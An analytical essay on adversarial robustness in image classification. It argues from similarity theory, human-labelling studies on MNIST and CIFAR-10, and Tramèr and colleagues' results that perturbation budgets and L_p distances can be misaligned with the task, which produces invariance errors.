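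Tramèr's paper includes two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, both at an L_2 distance of 19 from the original. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise. The paper uses the pair to show that L_2 doesn't measure what a picture means. A measure suited to naming the main object should place the noisy goldfinch closer to the original, but that measure would be wrong for a program that rejects noisy photographs before printing, because there the pineapple should be closer.

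Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, also fused handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to recognise either the digit or the object. They scored each network by the area under its accuracy curve over a range of perturbation sizes. The task affected the score even when the networks performed equally well to begin with and the pictures were roughly matched. This result concerns what networks learn, not which changes preserve a label, so it doesn't test the argument about alignment. But it does mean that a robustness score for one task is a poor guide to robustness on another, even when the pictures are similar.

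### Similar in what respect?

Philosophers and psychologists discussed a more general version of this problem decades before anyone attacked an image classifier. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and argued that calling two things similar conveys nothing until one names the respects in which they are similar. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) gives the example of Mary telling someone that John is similar to Bill. Her listener may not know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players, and by then the word "similar" contributes little.

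Goodman's example was luggage at an airport. A spectator compares the bags by shape, size and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner. Each would sort the same bags differently, so these are crossing tasks. For a classifier, the task's labels determine the respect in which inputs are compared, so by Goodman's argument, calling a change "small" is incomplete without specifying the task.

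Biologists once tried to measure similarity without specifying the respects in which organisms should be similar. According to Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), a blog post on the philosophy of classification, the numerical taxonomists of the 1960s and 1970s hoped that computed distances between organisms would give a theory-free classification. They got too many classifications, because different ways of combining the measurements gave different groups. They also had to choose how similar two organisms must be to belong to one group. Bacteriologists tended to use a threshold of 70%, while other biologists used 90%, 95% or even 99%. The perturbation budget plays the same role as that threshold, and the distance measure doesn't determine it. The taxonomists' methods remain useful for comparing gene sequences, where biologists have already decided what to compare.

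A theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 explains why the data alone could not settle the matter. Suppose we measure the similarity of two objects by counting the predicates (properties that an object either has or lacks) that are true of both. If two predicates count as the same whenever they are true of the same objects, each one corresponds to a set of objects. For n objects there are 2^n such sets. A set that contains two given objects may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so

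number of shared predicates = 2^(n−2)

This number is the same for every pair. Watanabe's result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

With four objects, a red 3, a green 3, a red 5 and a green 5, there are 16 predicates. The red 3 and the green 3 share four of them: "is a 3", "is not a red 5", "is not a green 5" and "is a digit". The red 3 and the green 5 differ in both shape and colour, but they also share four: "is a red 3 or a green 5", "is not a red 5", "is not a green 3" and "is a digit".

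It is reasonable to count an artificial predicate such as "is a red 3 or a green 5" less than "is a 3". Doing so gives some predicates more weight than others, and the theorem shows that only such a weighting can make one pair more similar than another. The theorem doesn't show that all weightings are equally good. A person's visual system may supply one weighting and a task another. L_p distance also has a weighting, since it treats every pixel alike.

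### How people's similarity judgements shift

The psychologist Amos Tversky built such weights into a model of human judgement. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, describes each object as a set of features, with A the features of a and B those of b:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A but not B) − β·f(B but not A)

The function f gives the combined weight of a set of features, and θ, α and β control how much the shared and unshared ones matter. Suppose a digit has just two features, shape with weight s and colour with weight c, and the weights in a set add up. The red 3 then has a similarity of θs − (α + β)c to the green 3 and θc − (α + β)s to the red 5. Subtracting the second from the first gives (θ + α + β)(s − c). So the red 3 is more similar to the green 3 if shape has more weight, and to the red 5 if colour does. The model can fit both tasks only if the weights change from one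 task to the other.

Tversky's experiments suggest that people change the weights. In one, 100 people saw the same drawing of a neutral face and chose the most similar of three other faces. Two of the choices, one frowning and one smiling, were the same for everyone. For half the participants, the third choice was another smiling face, and 44% of them chose the frowning face and 42% the shared smiling face. For the other half, the third choice was another frowning face, and 12% of them chose the shared frowning face and 80% the smiling face.

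Other participants had sorted the same sets of four faces into pairs. When two faces smiled, they most often paired the smiling faces, which left the neutral face with the frowning one. When two faces frowned, they most often paired the frowning faces, which left the neutral face with the smiling one. These two ways of sorting are crossing tasks, and the similarity judgements shifted toward whichever sorting was more common for that set. A distance computed from two images alone cannot reproduce this shift, because it would rank the frowning and smiling faces in the same order whatever the third face looked like.

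The effect also appeared with countries. When people were asked whether Sweden, Hungary or Poland was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. The average shift over 20 such sets was smaller, at 9 percentage points. These people were also judging overall similarity without a stated purpose. Someone told to name the digit would presumably not be swayed by the other pictures on the table. But the instructions would then set the weights, and the resulting measure would be specific to that task.

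Tversky also found that similarity judgements can depend on direction. Across 21 pairs of countries, people on average rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. For example, they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Direction also mattered when people compared letters flashed on a noisy screen. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people mistook the pair for identical in 17.1% of trials if the larger letter was the fixed standard and in 12.4% if the smaller one was.

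Asymmetry of this kind is a problem for L_p and every other symmetric distance. It is less of a problem for robustness, because the definition of alignment only compares distances from the same original and so allows asymmetric measures. Context is a bigger problem, because it reverses the kind of ordering that the definition uses.

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but reject the conclusion that it is empty. They argue that the comparison itself fixes the respects in which two things count as similar. They tested this on 24 students with drawings that had two incompatible readings, such as a comb-like figure whose last projection could be a fourth prong or part of the base. Each student saw the figure next to either a clearly three-pronged or a clearly four-pronged one, and listed how the two figures were alike and how they differed. On average, 15.75 descriptions per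 ambiguous figure matched the reading that the neighbouring figure suggested, and 4.86 matched the other reading. The researchers compare similarity to "two yoked chameleons", which constrain each other and so behave in a more orderly way than one alone.

Their reply keeps similarity viable as a subject for psychology because it makes the shifts predictable, but it is less helpful for finding a universal measure. A distance between deep embeddings, a network's internal lists of numbers, uses features that are fixed for each image before the comparison starts, whereas Medin's participants determined some features while comparing. *On the similarity of features* makes a related criticism of Tversky's model, arguing that people identify features by judging similarity and so can't define them independently of context.

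A shared measure can still be useful. *The role of similarity in categorization* grants that the objections have merit but concludes that similarity is constrained enough to explain many categories at least in part. A measure that follows the weights people usually give to shape, colour and texture could therefore suit many everyday tasks tolerably well, though its fit needs to be checked for each task.

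### Images that nobody can tell apart

A good reply to this argument is that people can see the difference between a red 3 and a green 3. If people can't tell two images apart, they have no basis for labelling them differently, whether they are reading digits, naming colours or judging ripeness. The set of images that look the same as the original would then be a sound neighbourhood for every task. It would be far from complete, since it leaves out every visible change, but it would give all classifiers a common minimum requirement.

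The reply works for tasks where people assign labels by looking, provided that "can't tell apart" means under the conditions in which people do the labelling. A radiologist who enlarges an image and adjusts its contrast can see specks that someone glancing at it would miss. The crossing-tasks argument doesn't contradict this minimum, because it concerns neighbourhoods that are complete as well as sound, and its examples all use visible changes.

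Some labels, however, come from tests rather than from how an image looks to people. Suppose two moles look identical in photographs, but biopsies find cancer in only one. The two photographs then have different correct labels. If a pattern too faint for people to see helps predict the biopsy result, a good classifier should respond to it. Training the classifier to give the same answer to all photographs that look alike would prevent it from using that pattern.

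If an attacker instead edits the file after the photograph is taken, the patient's diagnosis stays the same whatever the edit, even if it blanks out the picture. In both cases, the correct label doesn't depend on what a person can see. Strictly, such a task has no oracle in Tramèr's sense, because the oracle is a function of the image, and two patients with different diagnoses could have identical images.

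Hidden data cause a simpler failure. A program may have to use traces in the pixel values that people can't see to decide whether a picture carries a watermark, or which camera took it. An edit that removes the watermark can leave the picture looking the same, but it changes the correct answer from yes to no. A classifier that still answered yes would be making an invariance error within the supposedly universal minimum.

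### From a 3 to a 5 in unnoticeable steps

Even when people assign the labels by looking, the minimum requirement is incomplete, because "can't tell apart" is not transitive. A person may be unable to tell image A from image B, or B from C, yet still see a difference between A and C.

A picture of a 3 can fade into a picture of a 5 in 255 equal steps, with no pixel changing by more than one brightness level at each step. Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed changes of that size in photographs of birds, so people probably can't tell each image in the sequence from the next. If images that people can't tell apart always had the same correct label, each image would have the same label as the one before it, and the correct label for the 5 would also be 3.

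At least one imperceptible step must therefore change the label. Adding a garbage class for unreadable images doesn't solve the problem, because some step must then change the label from "3" to "unreadable". Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia also shows that similarity isn't transitive, but there the basis of comparison changes, because Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography and Cuba resembled Russia in politics. With the fading digits, the basis of comparison stays the same and small differences add up.

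If the majority decides the correct label, an invisible step can change it. The share of people who say "3" falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0% over the sequence, or about 0.4 percentage points per step on average. No step needs to noticeably change people's answers, but the majority answer has to change at some step. The minimum requirement is therefore safe for a clearly written 3, because almost everyone would still agree on the label if the image changed slightly, but it can fail for images near the boundary.

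A stricter definition restores transitivity but leaves almost no images in the neighbourhood. It counts two images as the same only if people can tell any third image from both or from neither. If a person first notices the fade after ten steps, they can tell the eleventh image from the first but not from the second, so the first two images count as different. The same reasoning separates every neighbouring pair for which such a third image exists.

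The fade also shows that measuring how different images look is not the same as being aligned with a task. Let x be the last image in the sequence that most people call a 3. An aligned measure must put every other 3 nearer to x than the next image in the sequence, including a 3 in obviously different handwriting. But the next image looks the same as x, so a measure of visible difference must put it nearer. Even a perfect measure of visible difference is therefore not aligned with the single task of reading digits. Leaving out images on which people disagree would remove this conflict, but the definition of alignment covers every input, and an attacker may choose an ambiguous one.

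## What goes wrong when the measure does not fit the task

An incomplete or unsound neighbourhood can hide two kinds of error. Write O for the oracle, and suppose the classifier f labels the original input x correctly. On an altered input x′, the classifier makes

- a sensitivity error if f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x)
- an invariance error if f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x)

A classifier makes a sensitivity error when it labels a 3 correctly but labels a slightly noisy copy of it as an 8. It makes an invariance error when someone redraws the 3 as a 5 and it still outputs "3". The same wrong label can be either error, depending on the original image. Labeling a 5 as a 3 is an invariance error if the attacker started from a 3, and a sensitivity error if the attacker started from another 5 that the classifier had labeled correctly.

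Because robust accuracy uses only the original's label, it cannot detect invariance errors.

### From unlimited changes to small ones

Early work on adversarial examples looked almost entirely for sensitivity errors. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for invariance errors in undefended networks. They built a network that maps each image to its own unique list of numbers, so it can be run backwards to turn a list into an image. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the first 1,000 numbers are the class scores and the rest don't affect the predicted label. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.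 A gradient-based search had nearly the same effect on a standard network.

They attributed these errors partly to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but not for using all of them. To test this, they added one pixel to each handwritten training digit, at a position that gave away the class. Two networks made no errors on the training images, but their error rates on test digits without the extra pixel were 74% and 57%. A modified loss lowered the second figure to 35%. Robust training is therefore not the only source of invariance errors.

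The changes in these experiments had no size limit, which makes invariance errors trivial to find if only the classifier's final answer matters. An attacker who starts from an 8 can replace it with any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) therefore limits the changes to the L_p budgets used in robustness research, and argues that training for robustness can make invariance errors more common.

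A simple example is a classifier that gives every input the same label. It can't make a sensitivity error, but it makes an invariance error whenever the correct label changes. A more realistic example rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying a digit. Images of handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white already, so L_infinity changes below 0.5 hardly affect this classifier. But a person can see a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.45. If that stroke turns a 1 into a 4, the classifier still labels the image a 1.

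A nearly perfect classifier can make both errors. One artificial task is to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3. A classifier that measures a point's length but ignores ten of its coordinates is almost always right on random points. For a typical point on the inner sphere, the ignored coordinates have a squared length of 10/500 = 0.02, and the others 0.98. An attacker can move the point to the outer sphere by stretching only the ignored coordinates until their squared length is 1.69 − 0.98 = 0.71. The move has length √0.71 − √0.02, or about 0.7, and doesn't change the classifier's answer. From the outer sphere, the attacker can shrink the other 490 coordinates and stretch the ignored ten enough to keep the point on that sphere, and the classifier will place it on the inner one.

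### Why no budget prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues, including several members of the 2019 team, used these examples to make an argument about any distance that is not aligned with the oracle. The argument depends on ε*, the distance from an input to the nearest input of another class.

Suppose that changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 and no smaller change turns it into another digit, so ε* is 20 pixels under L_0. Suppose also that shifting the 3 sideways by one pixel changes 60 pixels.

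- With a budget of 19, no altered input is another digit, but the shifted 3 is outside the neighbourhood. The classifier can misread it without losing any robust accuracy.
- With a budget of 60, the shifted 3 is inside, but so is the 5. A classifier that reads the 5 correctly fails on this image, and adversarial training teaches it to answer "3".
- With a budget between 20 and 59, both problems occur. The neighbourhood contains the 5 and still leaves out the shifted 3.

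The oracle makes neither of the two errors, because its answer changes exactly when the correct label does. The argument therefore doesn't show that every classifier must make one of them, despite the "fundamental tradeoffs" in the paper's title. The problem is the training objective. With a budget of 20, the oracle's robust accuracy on the 3 is zero. If a tenth of the test images have an ε* within the budget, the oracle scores at most 90%, while a classifier that keeps its answer when the label changes could score 100%. The oracle even has "sensitivity adversarial examples" by Tramèr's formal definition, which assumes that every change within the budget preserves the label. A budget below ε* leaves sensitivity errors outside the neighbourhood unpenalised, but it doesn't force the classifier to make them.

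### Digits that change class within the budget

To find out whether budgets in use were large enough to change labels, Tramèr and colleagues turned to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It was the only image task on which researchers had made classifiers robust to sizeable L_p changes. Their automated attack works without any knowledge of the classifier:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits of other classes.
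2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits by limited amounts, and find the result nearest to the 8. It might be a 3.
3. For L_0, group the pixels that differ strongly between the two digits into clusters, copy various combinations of clusters into the 8, and keep the version that a generative network rates as most plausible.
4. For L_infinity, move each pixel of the original towards the chosen digit by no more than the budget.

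Successful L_0 attacks changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a label other than the original. None of the unmodified digits met this condition.

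| Limit on the change | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 55% | not given |
| L_infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L_infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The L_0 figure may be slightly too high. The paper also reports that people agreed on the original label for 34 of the 100 images and reached no consensus on 18, which would bring the total to 107. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 successes in its text, which would bring the total to 100, but 55% in its table. For L_infinity at 0.3, it gives 14 in the text and 21% in the table. The larger figures may count every image whose most common label changed, whether or not 70% of people agreed.

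The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the result depends on the search method. An automated attack's failure to change a label doesn't prove that the neighbourhood is sound, because a person with an image editor may succeed. At 0.4, the neighbourhood was unsound for at least 88% of the hand-edited digits. The 26% at 0.3, a budget that researchers have used for adversarial training on MNIST, is also a lower bound.

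### A correct proof about the wrong label

If the neighbourhood is unsound, a classifier can be certified as robust and still disagree with people. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier proven to give the original label throughout the L_infinity neighbourhood of size 0.4 for 87% of MNIST test digits. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

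These scores are what one would expect from a classifier that never changes its answer. People changed the label of 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so such a classifier would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the answer stays constant. If the neighbourhood of a certified digit contains a digit of another class, the classifier must give both the same label, which is an invariance error.

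The researchers also compared an undefended network with several defences, using only images that people labelled differently from the originals. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on these images, alongside its usual robust accuracy. Binary-ABS, one of the defences, rounds pixels to black or white.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
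|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the L_0 examples, while five defended networks agreed with them on between 27% and 58%. Some of these examples exceed the defence's budget, such as those at 0.4 for the network trained at 0.3, so they don't count as successful attacks on it.

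This comparison is weaker evidence than the certified result. The column for 0.3 is based on about 21 images, so a single image changes a percentage by nearly five points. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the L_0 examples, slightly less often than two of the five defences did, and on none of the L_infinity examples.

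In a more controlled experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design with L_infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even budgets below 0.1 made the networks more prone to invariance errors than an undefended network, so choosing a cautious budget may not prevent these errors.

Protection against sensitivity errors did not extend as far beyond the training budget as the increase in invariance errors did. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 made more invariance errors than the undefended one on examples at 0.3 and above. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, also find limited protection beyond the training budget on CIFAR-10 photographs. One network trained at 2/255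 had 28.68% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 43.10% when trained at 8/255. They did not test changes that alter the correct label.

### Features that are too robust

A classifier that ignores the strokes that make a 3 into a 5 might be expected to misread many ordinary digits. Yet these classifiers had 99% accuracy on unmodified ones. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which the training data offer a convenient substitute for the feature that really determines the label. Each input has a hidden class z, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and these features:

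- x₁ = z/2. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁, so no L_infinity change smaller than 1/2 can alter it.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- Another d features are noisy, with mean z/√d and variance k.

For inputs in general, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. But people who compile datasets centre the digits and discard odd ones, which can strengthen accidental links between features and labels. The model represents this by reducing k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class in about 95% of the dataset, since (1 + 1/1.1)/2 ≈ 0.95.

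Suppose the L_infinity budget is 0.99. Since x₂ is either 1 or −1, no change within the budget can reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of about 95% on this dataset. But the same budget lets an attacker move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the correct label but not the classifier's answer. The attacker can make this classifier disagree with the oracle on every input. A classifier that uses only x₁ always agrees with the oracle, but its robust accuracy at this budget is zero. Training for robust accuracy would therefore select the wrong classifier.

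The noisy features account for sensitivity errors. A classifier trained for ordinary accuracy also gives them some weight, so changes of order 1/√d to each of them can together change its answer. The same dataset therefore has some features that are too fragile and others that are too robust.

MNIST seems to have overly robust features too. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 1/2 is fairly predictive of whether a digit is an 8, and L_infinity changes of 0.4 do not remove this correlation. This number is presumably a poor predictor in general, since people write with thick and thin pens.

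Researchers can vary an irrelevant feature at random in the training images, a technique called data augmentation, but they must know in advance that the feature is irrelevant. In the artificial task, randomizing x₂ and the noisy features would leave only x₁ to learn from. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly before adding L_infinity changes during training. Training with large budgets then became harder, which is consistent with such budgets requiring the classifier to misread digits. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

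### Photographs

MNIST is an unusually simple task, but in 2020 classifiers of photographs were not robust enough for the same test. Tramèr and colleagues instead gave the pair of altered goldfinch photographs and a similar ImageNet pair as examples. In the ImageNet pair, both versions are at an L_2 distance of 22 from the original, but one replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry and the other adds noise. A classifier that is robust at this distance must give the image the same label even after the crab is replaced.

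The pairs establish a conflict at distances of about 20, but a common L_2 budget for training ImageNet classifiers is 3. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) studied how small a change can be and still alter what people see. They used adversarially trained networks to design changes to photographs of animals, then showed each changed photograph for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose one of nine categories. At an L_2 distance of 30, about 90% of the answers differed from the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

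A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and people's answers withstand random noise of that size. But it is equivalent to changing every colour value by 0.077, or about 20 brightness steps, and is ten times the common training budget. People began choosing the intended category more than 10% of the time at a distance of about 9. The short viewing time does not explain this effect, since times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The study therefore shows that neighbourhoods of size 30 are unsound for most of the photographs tested, but it does not show this for a budget of 3.

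In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the usual L_infinity budget of 8/255. The best earlier entry on RobustBench had about 71%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered photographs that the network had got wrong.

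The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, or about 280, most people gave the same wrong label as the network. Most of the rest were too ambiguous to show a clear object. Sharif and colleagues' experiments had left open whether people would misname photographs at 8/255. These results suggest that they sometimes do, at least for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

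An unsound neighbourhood caused a different problem with these 280 or so images than it did on MNIST, where robust classifiers kept answers that had become wrong. Here the network changed its answer and most of the people agreed with the new one, but the benchmark counted it as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues examined only images that the network got wrong by the original label, so their study can't detect invariance errors, in which the network should have changed its answer and didn't, or show how common they are at 8/255.

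The paper also estimates that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly. This assumes that people are right on all 7,371 images that the network got right. It also isn't strictly a human robust accuracy, because the attacks were aimed at the network, and attacks aimed at people might cause more errors. But people misread some of the unaltered photographs too, so not every mistake is due to the attack. The estimate is close to the limit of about 90% that the paper predicts for ever larger networks and datasets. This is consistent with invalid images causing the limit, but doesn't prove it. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%, so most of its errors still count as errors, and the mismatch at 8/255 explains only part of the gap to perfect robustness.

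### Datasets whose classes are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the smallest L_infinity distance between any two training images with different labels in each of four standard datasets. These measurements seem to suggest that the usual perturbation budgets are safe. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains selected ImageNet classes.

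| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance is more than twice the budget, so the neighbourhoods of images with different labels don't overlap.

Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest example. After a change smaller than r, an input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays the same. They conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, and blame current training methods for the trade-off seen in practice. They note that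 they measured the separation between classes in samples, not in the full distribution of images, but consider close pairs from different classes too rare to matter on these test sets.

The theorem concerns only the labels of images in the dataset, but soundness depends on the correct label of every image in the neighbourhood, including images that no dataset contains. For example, suppose an image is a single pixel, the oracle labels it "bright" from 0.3 upwards and "dark" below that, and the dataset contains only the values 0.1 and 0.9. The classes in the dataset are 0.8 apart, so the theorem gives a classifier that switches from "dark" to "bright" at 0.5 and is robust to changes smaller than 0.4. If an attacker changes 0.1 to 0.4, the correct label becomes "bright", but the classifier still labels the image "dark". The classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the dataset, yet it makes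 an invariance error within the budget.

The human studies found the same thing in real datasets. The smallest distance between classes in MNIST is 0.737, more than twice the budget of 0.3, yet people relabelled 21% of the automated examples and 26% of the hand-made ones at that budget. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.212, more than six times the usual budget, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found images at that budget which most participants assigned to another class. Wide separation can even hide the problem, because a classifier can fit all its training data and still be robust at an unsound budget only if the neighbourhoods of differently labelled training images don't overlap, and a dataset with large gaps between its classes meets that condition.

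## Whether a perfect measure amounts to solving the task

L_p distances are not aligned with the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues prove (Lemma 4) that constructing an aligned distance to replace them is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input. They conclude that "in general we cannot hope to have such a distance function".

The lemma is correct and has a short proof, but it concerns a distance that never puts two inputs in the wrong order. A measure may be useful for robustness well before it reaches that standard, so finding a better one may not require solving image classification.

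### From a measure to a classifier and back

Suppose someone has an aligned distance. They store one labelled example of each class, α₁ to α_C, where C is the number of classes. To classify a new input x, they find the nearest stored example and copy its label. This always gives the correct label y:

1. One stored example, α_y, has the same correct label as x. All the others have different labels.
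2. Alignment puts every input in the class of x nearer to x than any input outside it. So dist(x, α_y) < dist(x, α_c) for every other class c.
3. The nearest stored example is therefore α_y.

The stored examples don't have to be typical. A barely legible 5 works as well as a neat one, because step 2 holds for every member of the class. If the oracle has a garbage class, that class needs a stored example too. For a digit task, an aligned distance must then put random noise nearer to a photograph of a tree than to any digit, because both belong to the garbage class.

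The published proof is longer. It uses one sequence of inputs in the class of x that get farther from x, and another sequence outside the class that get nearer. Its claim that the first distances have a strictly smaller limit than the second doesn't follow, since distances of 1 − 1/i and 1 + 1/i both tend to 1. The error is harmless because step 2 follows directly from the definition.

For the other direction, a classifier f that always agrees with the oracle gives the aligned distance introduced earlier:

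dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise

It isn't strictly a metric, because different images can be at distance 0. Setting the distance to 0 for identical images, 1 for different images with the same label and 2 for images with different labels makes it a metric, and it is still aligned.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called projected displacement. Like this distance, the exact form of projected displacement requires the correct label of every input.

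### Counting the calls for three classes

Suppose the task is to sort images into 3s, 5s and 8s, and a developer has stored one example of each. A new image is at a distance of 0.8 from the 3, 0.3 from the 5 and 0.6 from the 8, so it is a 5. Classifying it took three calls to the distance program. Conversely, a developer with a classifier can compare two images by calling it once on each.

| Job | Calls to an aligned distance | Calls to a perfect classifier |
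|---|---|---|
| Label one image | 3 | 1 |
| Compare two images | 1 | 2 |
| Label 1,000 images | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Compare every pair among 1,000 images | 499,500 | 1,000 |

The classifier needs only 1,000 calls for the last job because a program can store the labels and compare them. With C classes, labelling an image takes C distance calls, which is 1,000 for the usual ImageNet task. A fast program for either problem therefore gives a reasonably fast program for the other. If the number of calls grew exponentially with the number of pixels, the two problems would still be logically equivalent, but this would matter little in practice.

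The stored labels name the groups and also determine which task an aligned distance solves. In the earlier example of dogs and cats, one distance was aligned with two tasks, telling dogs from cats and naming a dog's breed. Storing one labelled dog and one labelled cat turns that distance into a classifier for the first task, while storing one labelled dog of each breed and one labelled cat turns it into a classifier for the second.

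The proof also suggests an easy way to test any proposed measure, by using it as a nearest-neighbour classifier. A single mistake shows that the measure is not aligned. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) studies classifiers of this kind, which label an image by the nearest of a set of stored or learned examples. It describes the versions based on L_p distances as not competitive on CIFAR-10, and gives this as one reason for trying LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a network's internal layers.

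### Distances that change smoothly

The lemma assumes exact alignment on every possible input. Four short derivations show how much depends on that assumption. They are not in Tramèr's paper, but follow from the definition of alignment and basic probability.

The first supports the pessimistic view. If two classes touch, no metric that changes continuously with the input can be aligned. Suppose classes A and B touch at an input p, meaning that both contain inputs arbitrarily close to p in pixel values. Take sequences a₁, a₂, … in A and b₁, b₂, … in B that both converge to p, and let a be any member of A.

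1. With aₙ as the original input, alignment requires dist(aₙ, a) < dist(aₙ, bₙ).
2. As n grows, continuity takes the left side to dist(p, a) and the right side to dist(p, p), which is 0.
3. So dist(p, a) = 0 for every a in A. By the triangle inequality, any two members of A are at distance 0 from each other.
4. The same argument, starting from bₙ, puts every member of B at distance 0 from p. The distance between any member of A and any member of B is then also 0.

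But alignment requires distances between the classes to be larger than those within them, which is a contradiction.

In the earlier one-pixel task, a pixel is "bright" from 0.3 upwards and "dark" below. A pixel of 0.299 is dark, so an aligned measure must put it nearer to a completely black pixel than to one of 0.300. The same holds for dark values even closer to the boundary, such as 0.2999. A continuous measure would therefore have to shrink the whole dark class to a point.

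If pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, the earlier fade from a 3 to a 5 can be continuous, so classes touch in any image task whose oracle covers all inputs. Stored images have a limited number of brightness levels, so their classes never touch, but a similar problem remains. If s is the distance between the last 3 in the fade and the next image, alignment requires every 3 to be less than s from that last 3, and so any two 3s to be less than twice s apart.

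This rules out exact alignment for a large family of learned measures. LPIPS can be written as the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, and ordinary networks compute embeddings that change continuously with the pixels, so more training data can't make such a distance aligned on all inputs. An aligned measure has to jump at the class boundary, so building one requires knowing where the boundary is, which is what the classifier is meant to learn.

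The result is less damaging if the measure is allowed to fail close to the boundary. In the one-pixel task, let g(x) be 0 up to a brightness of 0.25, rise steadily to 1 at 0.35, and stay there. The distance |g(x) − g(x′)| is continuous. If we leave out pixels between 0.25 and 0.35, it is 0 within each class and 1 between them. Defining g still requires knowing where the boundary is, but only roughly.

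### A measure that is usually right

A measure that sometimes gets the order wrong still yields a classifier, though an imperfect one. Draw an input x at random, along with one stored example from each class. For each wrong class, suppose the probability that its example is at least as near to x as the example with the correct label is at most η. The classifier can only be wrong if this happens for at least one wrong class, so

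error ≤ (C − 1) · η

With ten classes and η = 1%, the error is at most 9%. It reaches 9% only if no two wrong orderings occur on the same input. If they all occur on the same inputs, the error is at most 1%. With 1,000 classes, η = 1% gives an uninformative bound above 100%, and η would have to be about 0.01% to bring the bound down to 10%.

The reverse also holds approximately. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs and all classes are equally common. The 0-or-1 distance built from it can misorder a triple only if the classifier mislabels at least one of the three inputs, so it misorders at most 3% of random triples.

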